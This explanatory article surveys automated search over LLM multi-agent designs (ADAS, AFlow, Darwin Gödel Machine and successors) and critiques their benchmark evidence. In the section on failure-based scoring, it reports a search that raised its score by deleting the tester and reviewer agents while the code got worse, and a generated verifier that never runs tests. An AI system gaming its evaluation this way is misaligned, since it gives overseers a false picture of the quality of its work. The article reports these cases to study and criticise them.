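# Automated search over LLM multi-agent system designs: how ADAS, AFlow and related methods work, and how far templates limit them

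## Agents, workflows and the problem of designing them

Automated design of multi-agent systems is a research area in which a program, usually a language model, works out how several language-model calls should cooperate on a task. The program proposes a design, runs it on sample tasks, reads the score and tries again. Otherwise, engineers write the instructions for each call, choose the order of the calls, and adjust both by hand until the results improve. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) named the area, ADAS for short, and argued that learned designs would replace hand-made ones, as they have elsewhere in machine learning. Researchers still dispute how far this has happened and how much human design remains in the automated methods.

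A large language model takes in text, its *prompt*, and returns text. A *role* is the part of the prompt that gives the model a job or an identity, such as critic or chemist. An *agent*, loosely, is a language model with a prompt and a job, sometimes with memory and tools such as a search engine; Hu and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition. A *workflow* is the order and logic of the calls. A *multi-agent system* is several calls with different instructions or roles that pass text to one another to solve one task. Here is a small one, with a solver, a critic and a reviser:

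```python
def forward(task):
    answer = ask("solver", "Think step by step, then answer.", task)
    for attempt in range(5):
        verdict, feedback = ask("critic", "Approve, or list the mistakes.",
                                task, answer)
        if verdict == "approve":
            break
        answer = ask("reviser", "Use the feedback to answer again.",
                     task, answer, feedback)
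    return answer
```

The helper `ask` sends a role, an instruction and some text to the model and returns the reply. For an arithmetic problem, the solver writes an answer, and the critic reads the problem and answer and either approves or lists mistakes. If it lists mistakes, the reviser writes a new answer and the process returns to the critic, for up to five rounds. All three agents can be the same model, since only their prompts and the text they receive differ. A task takes two calls if the critic approves at once and eleven if it never does. The whole design is a dozen lines of text, so a model that can write Python can write an alternative. Hu and colleagues build a nearly identical program, except that their reviser sees every earlier attempt. Their program uses under 100 lines of *framework code*, meaning task-neutral helpers like `ask`.

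*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes such programs as nodes and edges. A node is one model call with four settings: the model, the prompt, the temperature (how random the output is) and the output format. Edges connect the calls, and here they are the loop and the early exit. *AFlow* represents edges as code rather than as a graph because a basic graph needs awkward extensions to express an `if`.

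### Patterns that people designed by hand

The same few hand-designed patterns appear in almost every paper in the area. They serve as baselines to beat or as *seed agents*, which are complete, hand-written agents given to the search as starting examples.

Chain of thought is the simplest design. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, and the example shows 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. This more than doubled the score of the largest models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The gain disappeared when the researchers had the model print a row of dots in place of the steps, or reason only after answering. Later papers mostly drop the worked examples and tell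 the model to think step by step.

Chain of thought with self-consistency (CoT-SC) runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and returns the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 samples from PaLM-540B and raised its GSM8K accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the model gets a question right more than half the time, a large enough vote is almost always right, and that even 30 percent can be enough if the wrong answers vary widely. If the wrong answers cluster on one mistake, however, voting selects that mistake. Hu and colleagues use five samples, as do Zhang and colleagues, who also set the temperature of GPT-4o mini to 0. If that setting applied to this baseline, the five answers would be nearly identical and voting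 would make little difference.

Self-refine uses one model for all three roles in the solver, critic and reviser loop. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) ran it for up to four rounds on seven tasks. GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 on writing a sentence that must include up to 30 given concepts, but only from 92.9 to 93.1 on maths. The critic was the weakest part of the loop. On maths, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. When an outside source could flag wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points.

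Debate replaces the critic with other agents that answer the same question. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked for an update. One problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 and the other 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595, which is correct. With three agents and two rounds, debate scored 81.8 percent on arithmetic, against 69.0 for a majority vote and 67.0 for a single agent. On GSM8K the scores were 85.0, 81.0 and 77.0, with margins of about 4 points, so debate's lead over voting there is within the margin of error.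 Debate also needs at least six model calls, against three for the vote. Du and colleagues list majority voting as a multi-agent method, while Wang and colleagues describe the same procedure as a self-ensemble of a single model.

Role assignment tells the model to answer as an expert. *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 write an expert identity for each question, modelled on three examples, and then answer in that identity. GPT-4 judged the answers to 500 questions and preferred the expert answer 48.5 percent of the time and the plain one 23 percent. The expert answers were also over a quarter longer, and model judges tend to reward length. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini with and without expert roles. Roles made answers deeper but less clear, and the average score barely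 changed, from 4.39 out of 5 with no role to 4.38 with the best method of choosing one.

Hu and colleagues rebuilt all five patterns on one framework and ran them with GPT-3.5 on a reading test (DROP), multilingual school maths (MGSM) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Pattern | Construction | DROP (F1) | MGSM (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | one call | 64.2 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
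| CoT-SC | five samples, then a vote or a merging call | 64.4 | 28.2 | 30.5 |
| Self-refine | up to five revisions | 59.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| Debate | debaters with different roles, two rounds | 60.6 | 39.0 | 31.4 |
| Role assignment | one call picks a role from a set list, one answers | 65.8 | 30.1 | 31.1 |

The margins are about 1 point on DROP and 3 on the others. The five patterns are indistinguishable on GPQA, debate leads clearly on MGSM, and on DROP both debate and self-refine do worse than a single chain-of-thought call. These mixed results are the practical reason to use search, since nobody can say in advance which pattern suits a new task.

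Hu and colleagues also report a worryingly low GSM8K baseline of 34.9 percent for chain of thought with GPT-3.5. Du and colleagues had got 77.0 percent from a single ChatGPT-based agent a year earlier, and Madaan and colleagues 74.8 percent from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The studies differ in prompts, question samples and model versions, and Hu and colleagues' framework, which makes the model reply in a strict JSON format, may also have lowered the score. The best agent their search found on MGSM reached 69.5 percent on GSM8K, which is about double their own baseline but below what the other two groups got with simple prompting.

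### The design problem

Hu and colleagues split the problem into three parts. The *search space* is the set of designs a method can express, and therefore find. The *search algorithm* is the procedure for exploring that space. The *evaluation function* scores each design, usually on accuracy, though it could also measure cost, speed or safety.

In the solver, critic and reviser example, a search over prompts alone can reword the critic's instruction but cannot add a second solver. A search over the links among a fixed set of agents can change which agent reads which output but cannot create a new kind of step. A search over all Python programs can in theory reach any design, because Python is Turing-complete. In practice, a language model proposes the programs it is most likely to write. Madžar and Mekterović (2026) argue in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, a survey that shares its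 title with Hu and colleagues' paper, that the real search space is the model's prior over code.

Zhang and colleagues put the same problem as a formula:

W* = argmax G(W, T), over all workflows W in the search space S

Here T is the task, G is the evaluation function and W* is the best workflow. A search algorithm A returns W = A(S, G, T), the best workflow it found in twenty or thirty attempts, which may not be W*. People make many of the design choices when they define the search space S. AFlow fixes the model, temperature and output format, and searches over prompts, connecting code and a set of *operators*, which are hand-written reusable steps such as "review and revise".

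### Which tasks give the score, and which model does the work

A search keeps the design that scored best, and some of that score is luck. An agent with a true accuracy of 50 percent, tested on 128 questions, has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Among thirty equally good agents with independent errors, the winner would score roughly 9 points above its true accuracy. Real candidates are tested on the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated and the inflation is smaller, though still present. Researchers therefore score designs on a *validation set* during the search and judge the chosen design on a separate *test set*.

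Hu and colleagues used 128 validation and 800 test questions for most subjects, 32 and 166 for GPQA, and 20 and 60 for the ARC puzzles. They used test results for selection once, when they picked the three ARC agents with the best test accuracy to try with other models. This biases those agents' GPT-3.5 scores upward. Zhang and colleagues used 20% of each dataset for validation and 80% for testing. They ran a blank workflow five times on the validation part and kept only the problems whose scores varied most, presumably because problems that every design solves, or that none solves, don't help distinguish good designs from bad.

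Most methods also use two models. The *meta agent*, which Zhang and colleagues call the optimizer, writes and revises designs. The *executor* runs inside the designed system and answers the tasks. Hu and colleagues paired GPT-4o as meta agent with GPT-3.5 as executor, and Zhang and colleagues paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with several executors, chiefly GPT-4o mini. Using a cheaper model as executor saves money because the executor makes most of the calls. In the example above, testing thirty designs on 128 questions takes 3,840 runs. At up to eleven calls per run, that could require over 42,000 executor calls, while the meta agent needs a few calls per design. Hu and colleagues spent about $300 on a typical search and $500 on ARC, mostly on the executor. Using two models complicates the comparison with hand-made baselines, because a stronger model can write its own knowledge of the task into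 the weaker model's prompts.

### Precursors

The three-part formulation comes from neural architecture search, in which researchers automated the layout of neural networks and divided the problem into search space, search strategy and performance estimation. Once language models could follow instructions, researchers began searching over prompts too. Madžar and Mekterović trace this line of work through OPRO (2023), which gives a model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one. One instruction found this way, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", scored 80.2 percent on GSM8K. In DSPy (2023), a person writes the program as a chain of modules and a compiler fills in the prompts. The compiler runs the program on training inputs and reuses the intermediate steps from successful runs as worked examples. Neither method changes the workflow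 that the person wrote.

Other projects searched over roles and links. AutoAgents (2023) has a model draft a team of experts for each task. EvoAgent (2024) uses a language model to mutate and recombine agents' roles, personas and skills, and another call to filter the offspring. GPTSwarm (2024) represents agents as nodes in a graph and gives each possible link a probability. It samples graphs, scores them, and raises the probabilities of links that appear in high-scoring ones. It can change the links between agents and refine their prompts but cannot invent a new kind of agent. Meta Agent Search (Hu and colleagues, August 2024) writes the whole system as code, so it can search over prompts, roles, links and tools together.

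### The recurring benchmarks

- DROP: questions about a passage that require counting, comparing or arithmetic, scored by overlap with the reference answer (F1).
- MGSM: school maths word problems in several languages.
- GSM8K: school maths word problems in English.
- MATH: competition mathematics; Zhang and colleagues use 617 problems of the hardest level.
- GPQA: multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts at graduate level.
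- ARC: coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples; Hu and colleagues kept to grids of at most 5 × 5.
- TravelPlanner: multi-day itineraries that must respect a budget and other constraints.
- SWE-bench: real bug reports from open-source Python projects, where a fix counts if the project's tests pass.
- BrowseComp-Plus: questions about hard-to-find facts, with a fixed collection of documents to search.

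The first six require a single checkable answer, and most of the early evidence comes from them. The other three require long plans, code changes or many rounds of searching, which is closer to what people now want agents to do.

### The positions

Hu and colleagues argue that a search should cover whole programs, because any narrower space may exclude the best design. AFlow is based on the view that twenty or thirty attempts are too few for an unbounded space, and that a search does better when it combines fixed parts already known to work. Other researchers object that seed agents and operators already contain human solutions, and want systems written from only the task description and a scoring rule. Others would rather train a model to write systems than run a new search for each task. ScoreFlow (2025), for example, fine-tunes a generator on pairs of workflows, giving more weight to pairs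 with a larger gap in score. Sceptics expect much of the reported advantage to disappear when these systems are compared with a single model that uses the same number of calls for a plain majority vote.

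## Searching whole programs from an archive of earlier agents

Hu and colleagues base their case for searching whole programs on the history of machine learning. Engineers designed image features by hand until convolutional networks learned better ones from data. Automated search later produced better network layouts, and a language model has written training objectives that beat most hand-made ones. Hu and colleagues expect learned designs to replace hand-made agents too, because many building blocks are still undiscovered and researchers could never try all the ways of combining them.

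ADAS uses code as its search space partly because code can express any design, and partly because language models are already good at writing it. A model is likely to propose worse designs in a custom graph notation it doesn't know. Code also lets a search reuse existing software, such as a retrieval library, and a person can read the resulting program. The case for code depends on the quality of the model's proposals, since a search tries only about thirty designs.

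### Meta Agent Search, step by step

Hu and colleagues' framework provides a class for model calls (each with a role, a temperature and a list of output fields), a labelled container for passing text between calls, and a function that makes the model reply in JSON. The meta agent writes one function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer.

1. Hu and colleagues fill the archive with hand-written agents and their scores. This step is optional. They used five seed agents on ARC and seven elsewhere. Besides the patterns already described, the seeds include a "step-back" agent that states the relevant principles before solving, and a "quality-diversity" agent that collects varied answers and picks one.
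2. The meta agent reads a description of the task with an example question, the framework code, a list of common coding mistakes and the whole archive. It returns its reasoning, a name and the code for `forward`. The prompt asks for "interestingly new" designs and encourages the model to borrow ideas from academic papers.
3. The meta agent reviews its proposal twice. In one review it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it is not new, and looks for bugs. In the other it checks the code against the list of common mistakes.
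4. The program runs on the validation questions. If it crashes, the meta agent reads the error message and repairs the code, up to five times.
5. The program and its score go into the archive, whether the score is good or bad, and the loop returns to step 2.

Each design takes three meta agent calls if nothing crashes and at most eight otherwise. Hu and colleagues ran 25 iterations on ARC and 30 on the other benchmarks, so a search needs at most 240 such calls. Most of the $300 to $500 cost came from the executor, and they estimated that GPT-4o mini would perform better than GPT-3.5 in that role at a third of the price.

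The meta agent receives only one score for each finished design. It does not see which questions the design got wrong or what the agents wrote while working. Hu and colleagues name this as a weakness, and most later work in this line tries to fix it.

### What the search found

The table compares the best agent from each search with the best hand-made agent and with OPRO, which searches only over instructions. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The margins are 95 percent intervals.

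| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | OPRO | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 ± 0.9 (role assignment) | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
| MGSM (%) | 39.0 ± 3.4 (debate) | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.9 ± 3.2 (CoT-SC) | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| GPQA (%) | 31.6 ± 3.2 (self-refine) | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |
| ARC (%) | 8.0 ± 3.2 (CoT-SC) | not run | 13.7 ± 3.9 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are much larger than the margins of error. The DROP margins look too narrow for 800 questions, but the gap would still be clear with a margin of 3 points. On MMLU and GPQA the intervals overlap, and OPRO comes within about 2 points of the program search, so these two benchmarks are not good evidence that searching code beats searching prompts. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge these questions need, which no arrangement of calls can supply. On DROP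 and MGSM it has the knowledge but makes mistakes that a second look can catch.

The ARC result is weaker than it looks. The confidence intervals overlap, and 13.7 percent is the best of 25 test scores, so it includes some luck. The margin of error is also about what 300 separate puzzles would give, but each agent tried the same 60 puzzles five times. Repeated attempts at one puzzle tend to succeed or fail together, so the true margin of error is probably wider. The best agent solved about eight puzzles in 60, and CoT-SC solved about five.

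None of these intervals accounts for the chance that another search run would find a better or worse agent. Hu and colleagues report only one extra MGSM run, which started from an empty archive and reached 67.5 percent, 14 points above the seeded run.

### Transfer to other tasks and models

Hu and colleagues next ran the three best MGSM agents unchanged on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, where the hand-made baselines were unusually low, the best reached 69.5 percent, against 43.6 for the best hand-made agent. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into the same kind of problem, it scored 31.2 against 18.0. On SVAMP and ASDiv, two easier sets of word problems, the leads shrank to 4.1 and 2.6 points, with overlapping confidence intervals.

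Outside maths, one of the agents scored 71.9 on DROP, 6 points above the best hand-made agent. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, which makes this gain less surprising. The best transferred agent scored 67.0 on MMLU and 29.9 on GPQA, compared with 65.9 and 31.6 for the best hand-made agents, and both differences are within the error. These results are therefore good evidence of transfer to tasks that involve arithmetic, but they provide no evidence of transfer to other tasks.

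The test of transfer across models used the three best ARC agents, all found with GPT-3.5 as executor. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved:

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Best hand-made agent | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
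| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

The discovered agents don't consistently outperform the hand-made ones, contrary to Hu and colleagues' claim. The agent that won with GPT-3.5 does slightly worse than self-refine on Haiku and Sonnet. Dynamic Memory and Refinement leads clearly on GPT-4o, by 14 points, and leads by 9 points on Sonnet, where the intervals just overlap. Hu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5 judging its own work badly and needing an elaborate feedback scheme, while stronger models do better with simple feedback and more rounds of revision. If so, a search fits its design to the executor, and a new executor may call for a new search. The model also matters more than the design here, since switching from GPT-3.5 to Sonnet added 19 points to plain chain of thought.

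### The best ARC agent, call by call

The Structured Feedback and Ensemble agent shows what the search produces. On ARC an agent does not draw the answer grid. It writes a Python program that turns input grids into output grids, and the framework provides one tool that runs the program on the puzzle's example grids and another that applies it to the test grid. The agent works in five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Model calls |
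|---|---|---|
| Propose | Five calls each write a program; the agent keeps those that solve at least one example | 5 |
| General critique | One call comments on each program in the manner of a human reviewer | 5 |
| Expert critique | An efficiency, a readability and a simplicity expert comment on each program | 15 |
| Refine | The model rewrites each program three times | 15 |
| Decide | One call reads the three best programs and writes the final one | 1 |

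That makes 41 calls, compared with one for chain of thought. The agent makes fewer calls if some of the first programs fail every example. With *k* programs left, it makes 6 + 7*k* calls, or 13 if only one is left.

Some of this work looks useless, because readability and simplicity have little to do with whether a program produces the right grid. Worse, the agent merges the critiques from 20 calls by splitting them into words, deleting repeated words and joining the rest in arbitrary order. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to avoid redundancy, but it gives the refining call a jumble of words instead of sentences. The gain more likely comes from the steps that run code, where the agent generates five programs, discards those that fail every example and passes on the three that solve the most.

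A human engineer would probably notice this and delete the critiques. Meta Agent Search scores agents only on accuracy, so the score doesn't reward deleting them or show which stage helped. Hu and colleagues also did not test chain of thought with 41 attempts per puzzle; their CoT-SC baseline uses five samples.

The winning agent developed gradually, as the archive is meant to allow. In iteration 3 the meta agent wrote a design that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best. It introduced varied feedback in iteration 5, expert reviewers in iteration 11 and human-like feedback in iteration 12. The winning agent uses all of these.

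The other published agents also recombine familiar parts. The "Multi-Step Peer Review Agent" for GPQA has four experts answer the question, critique each other's answers and revise their own, then merges the results, using 21 calls. This combines debate with self-refine and adds roles. The "Verified Multimodal Agent" for MGSM writes a visual representation of the problem, checks it and then solves the problem, although it runs on GPT-3.5, which handles only text. Both examples fit Madžar and Mekterović's point that the search space is, in practice, whatever the model tends to write.

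### Letting the agent rewrite itself

The meta agent in Meta Agent Search never changes. Hu and colleagues suggested improving it by the same method, and all three worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which the agent being tested also writes the next version of itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible for real software, so the DGM tests each new version on a benchmark instead.

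It starts from one coding agent, a language model with one tool for shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of the 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, o1, reads the log of a coding task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a bug report. The parent then edits its own code to make that improvement. The resulting agent, the child, joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

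The choice of parent is random, with weights that favour good agents with few children:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. The latter is only about twice the weight of an agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children (0.047), so weak designs keep a real chance of being developed. On SWE-bench, the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56.

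Zhang, Hu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench. For Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, o3-mini solved the tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes. They also ran versions with one part removed:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive, always edit the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
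| Fixed meta agent, as in Meta Agent Search | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edit the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |

The archive matters most, since without it the search barely improves on the starting agent. Self-modification adds 10 or 11 points, but the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the run with a fixed meta-agent. Each SWE-bench score also has a margin of error of about 7 points because it is based on only 200 tasks. The lead on Polyglot is more believable, since three full runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

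The scores in the table come from the same tasks that guided the search. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent on the whole benchmark, its score fell from 38.0 to 30.7 percent, while the starting agent stayed at about 14. The gain over the starting agent was still there, but about a third smaller. The model that proposes improvements also sees the hidden tests for the failed SWE-bench task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and found no sign of hard-coded answers.

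The best agents view files by line range, edit by replacing a piece of text, make several attempts at a task and ask another model to choose among them. These changes improve a single coding agent more than they create a team of agents. The SWE-bench agent transferred well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it solved 59.5 percent of tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. The Polyglot agent transferred poorly, gaining only about 1 point over the starting agent with either Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

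*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, places the DGM in a line of similar systems. An earlier one, Gödel Agent, edits its own code while it runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself during a task.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) presents the successor to the DGM. The DGM gets better at improving itself only because solving its tasks and editing its own code are both coding. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore put the agent that solves tasks and the agent that edits programs into one program, all of which can be changed. They ran each method five times on predicting whether conferences accepted research papers and on writing reward functions for a simulated robot.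 The median test score was 0.71 on paper acceptance and 0.37 on reward functions, compared with 0.00 and 0.21 with a fixed meta agent, their stand-in for Hu and colleagues' method.

The score of zero overstates the difference. The starting agent fails at paper review because its answers are in the wrong format, and the fixed meta agent usually did not correct this. By contrast, Meta Agent Search as Hu and colleagues ran it starts from several working agents and has helper code for formatting. A DGM that the researchers adapted to each task by hand is a better comparison, and it scored 0.59 and 0.35. The new system's results were not statistically significantly different from these, so editable meta agents can so far replace the hand adaptation but have not clearly beaten it.

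### Telling the search what went wrong

A group at Berkeley changed the score instead of the meta agent. In *Automating Algorithm Discovery* (December 2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues applied OpenEvolve to a team of three software agents: a coder, a tester and a reviewer. OpenEvolve has a language model make small edits to a program and keeps the versions that score best. The group based the score on MAST, its list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, such as an agent ignoring its role or declaring success without checking. A language model reads each run's transcript and marks the failures, and the score is 1 / (1 + number of failures).

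The starting team had 38 failures over six small programming tasks, such as writing a Sudoku game, for a score of 0.136. After 46 iterations the score was 0.50, or about one failure per task. The most effective edit, at iteration 16, narrowed the prompts. The coder's prompt, for example, now ended by telling it not to plan, review or explain. Iteration 22 added a fourth agent to verify the work, and iteration 30 gave each message a named recipient.

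The new verifier checks that the code parses, that the tests contain a test function or an assertion, and that they mention a function from the code, but it never runs the tests. A lower failure count therefore doesn't necessarily mean better software. Cemri and colleagues report before-and-after failure counts for the six tasks that guided the search, but no results on new tasks.

In their main run, Cemri and colleagues did not let the search change the number of agents. When they lifted that restriction, the search removed the tester and the reviewer and added a second coder. With no agent left to verify the work, the verification failures disappeared and the score rose to about 0.5, even though the code got worse. They concluded that a search needs hard requirements, such as a mandatory verification step. The original restriction had prevented this misleading gain, which counts against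 the view that fewer restrictions are always better.

Two systems from 2026 use more detailed feedback. *GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) keeps a population of five programs, starting from Hu and colleagues' hand-written agents. In each round a model reads two parent programs and writes a child that combines them. The prompt includes up to three validation runs that each parent got right and six that it got wrong, without the correct answers. Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, served as both meta agent and executor.

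Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran the same search with scores alone. On MGSM, adding the run samples raised test accuracy from 56.7 to 91.6 percent, while Meta Agent Search reached 40.6 percent from the same starting agents. On ARC, the samples raised accuracy only from 56.7 to 58.0 percent, well within the error for 200 puzzles. The gain on MGSM was large because the hand-written agents returned answers in the wrong data type, so none scored above 12.5 percent even though the model can clearly do school maths. A model shown six such errors can add a line to convert the answer, while one given only a low score has to guess what went wrong. Some of what these searches discover is therefore ordinary debugging, which is useful but has little to do with how agents should cooperate.

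In *ADIAS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that an archive of agents and their scores is the wrong kind of memory, because the meta agent must work out afresh each round which problems remain and which fixes have failed. Their system keeps a list of recurring failures, with the evidence for each, past attempts to fix it and its current status. Each round, the model picks a few failures to work on, chooses the earlier agent that is the best starting point for them, and changes at most three components.

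Jiang and colleagues tested it on multi-step tasks, such as household chores in a text world. It averaged 78.4 over five benchmarks, against 62.6 for the system from *Hyperagents*. On three of the benchmarks, when they replaced the list with a raw archive of agents, scores, transcripts and diagnoses, the average fell from 88.8 to 52.7. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the archive version kept returning to two early high-scoring agents and never identified that the game required "get 1 quartz" instead of the agent's "get quartz".

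Their system has a head start because it looks up public advice about the task before the first round. Without that step, its three-benchmark average was 72.9, still well above the raw archive's. On τ-Bench, a customer-service test, a hand-written agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, with some memory, scored 75.0 percent. With the same model, three of the automated systems that edit more than prompts scored between 43.8 and 59.4, and only Jiang and colleagues' system beat the hand-written agent, with 81.3. Every τ-Bench score they report is a multiple of 1/32, so the test probably had 32 episodes, which would make that a lead of two episodes.

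## Tree search over a fixed set of operators

AFlow writes workflows as code, as Hu and colleagues do in Meta Agent Search. Zhang and colleagues object to how Meta Agent Search uses its thirty attempts. They argue that the useful lessons get lost in its growing archive, so the model keeps inventing new programs when it should be improving a good one.

As an example, they print the best agent they found with Hu and colleagues' method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one passage. Three experts answer the question. Then one agent retrieves facts from "a knowledge base", another verifies them, and three more refine the answer. This round runs twice before a last call merges everything, for 14 calls in all. The program contains no knowledge base, and the retrieval agent is an ordinary model call, so it can only write down facts the model learned in training.

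Zhang and colleagues address this by giving the search a few steps already known to be useful, fixing as many other settings as possible, and using the attempts to try different combinations of steps and prompt wordings.

### Nodes, edges and operators

Each node is a model call with its settings, and the edges are the code between the calls. Zhang and colleagues shrink the space of all such workflows to

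S = {(P₁, …, Pₙ, E, O₁, …, Oₙ)}

where each P is a prompt, E is the connecting code and each O is an operator. The other settings of a node do not appear because the researchers fix them. An operator packs one or more nodes, and the code between them, into a single function that a workflow can call. There are seven:

| Operator | What it does | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes an answer, or a piece of code, from the problem | 1 |
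| Format | Puts a finished solution into the required form | 1 |
| Review and Revise | One call comments on a solution, another rewrites it | 2 |
| Ensemble | Labels the candidate solutions A, B, C and so on, and asks the model for the letter of the best | 1 |
| Test | Runs code on the problem's public tests; after a failure, a call reads the error and rewrites the code | 0 to 3 |
| Programmer | Writes a Python program, runs it and returns the output, trying again if it crashes | 1 to 3 |
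| Custom | Makes one call with a prompt that the meta agent writes | 1 |

With the Custom operator and ordinary Python, the meta agent can write nearly any arrangement of calls that Meta Agent Search could, except that it can't change the model, temperature or format. The operators mainly affect which designs it is likely to propose, which matters a lot when it can make only twenty proposals.

The instructions to the meta agent restrict the search further. The agent may write prompts only for Custom, because the other operators come with their own. It must make one modification per round and keep the workflow's complexity at or below ten. The instructions also specifically suggest reviewing, revising and ensembling, and explain how an ensemble works.

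A person also decides which operators each search gets. Searches on maths use Custom, Ensemble and Programmer. Searches on reading questions use Custom, Ensemble and a version of Generate, and searches on programming problems use Custom, Ensemble, Test and a version of Generate that writes code. For a new task, Zhang and colleagues tell users of their software to set up the operators themselves. Letting a maths solver run Python is arguably the most valuable design decision in the workflow, and a person makes it before the search begins. *A²Flow* (2025) has a model generate the operators instead.

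### The loop

1. The search starts from a blank template, a workflow with a single node and no prompt. Its runs also serve to filter the validation problems, keeping those whose scores vary most.
2. The program picks a parent from the three best workflows so far plus the blank template. The choice is random, with a preference for high scores.
3. The meta agent reads the parent's code, every modification that earlier rounds tried on that parent and whether each one helped, and logs of failed problems with the model's output and the expected answer. It then writes a new workflow that differs from the parent by one modification.
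4. The executor runs the new workflow on the validation problems five times, and the program takes the average.
5. The program stores the modification and its effect with the parent, and adds the new score to a common list that step 2 uses.
6. The search stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if the three best workflows have not changed for five rounds.

Step 3 shows the meta agent which problems went wrong and how, information that Meta Agent Search did not provide. It also gives the meta agent a shorter history, with only the attempts on one parent instead of the whole archive.

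Zhang and colleagues print the log of their search on MATH. All its scores are multiples of 1/595, which fits five runs over 119 problems. A fifth of the 617 MATH problems is 123, so the filter in step 1 seems to have removed almost nothing. That would make sense if the executor ran at temperature 0, the setting they report for every model except DeepSeek-V2.5. Repeated runs would then give nearly the same answers, and few problems would show much variation.

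The same setting makes step 4 look inefficient. Twenty rounds of five runs over 119 problems come to 11,900 workflow runs, about three times as many as Hu and colleagues used in a typical search. Repeating the same problems reduces the noise from the model's randomness, which is small at temperature 0, but not the noise from the choice of those 119 problems. On a larger benchmark, running each workflow once on five times as many problems would take the same number of workflow runs and reduce both.

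### How much of this is Monte Carlo tree search

Zhang and colleagues call their algorithm a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game programs use to choose moves. In the textbook version, each node of the tree is a position in a game and each branch is a move. The program walks down from the root, favouring moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried. At the bottom it adds a new position, plays the game out from there, and updates the average result of every position on the path back to the root.

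AFlow keeps the names of the four phases of Monte Carlo tree search but changes most of what happens in them. Each tree node is a complete workflow, so the program can score it directly without a playout. The program picks from a flat list of three or four candidates rather than walking down the tree, and it doesn't count how often it has visited each one. It records good and bad results with the parent but doesn't change the parent's score or pass anything further up. This makes AFlow closer to an evolutionary search that keeps a record of each candidate's children. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to standard Monte Carlo tree search in one respect, because it is less likely to select parents that already have many children.

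Using whole workflows as nodes lets the search produce one program that works for a class of problems, whereas a textbook search would plan afresh for each problem.

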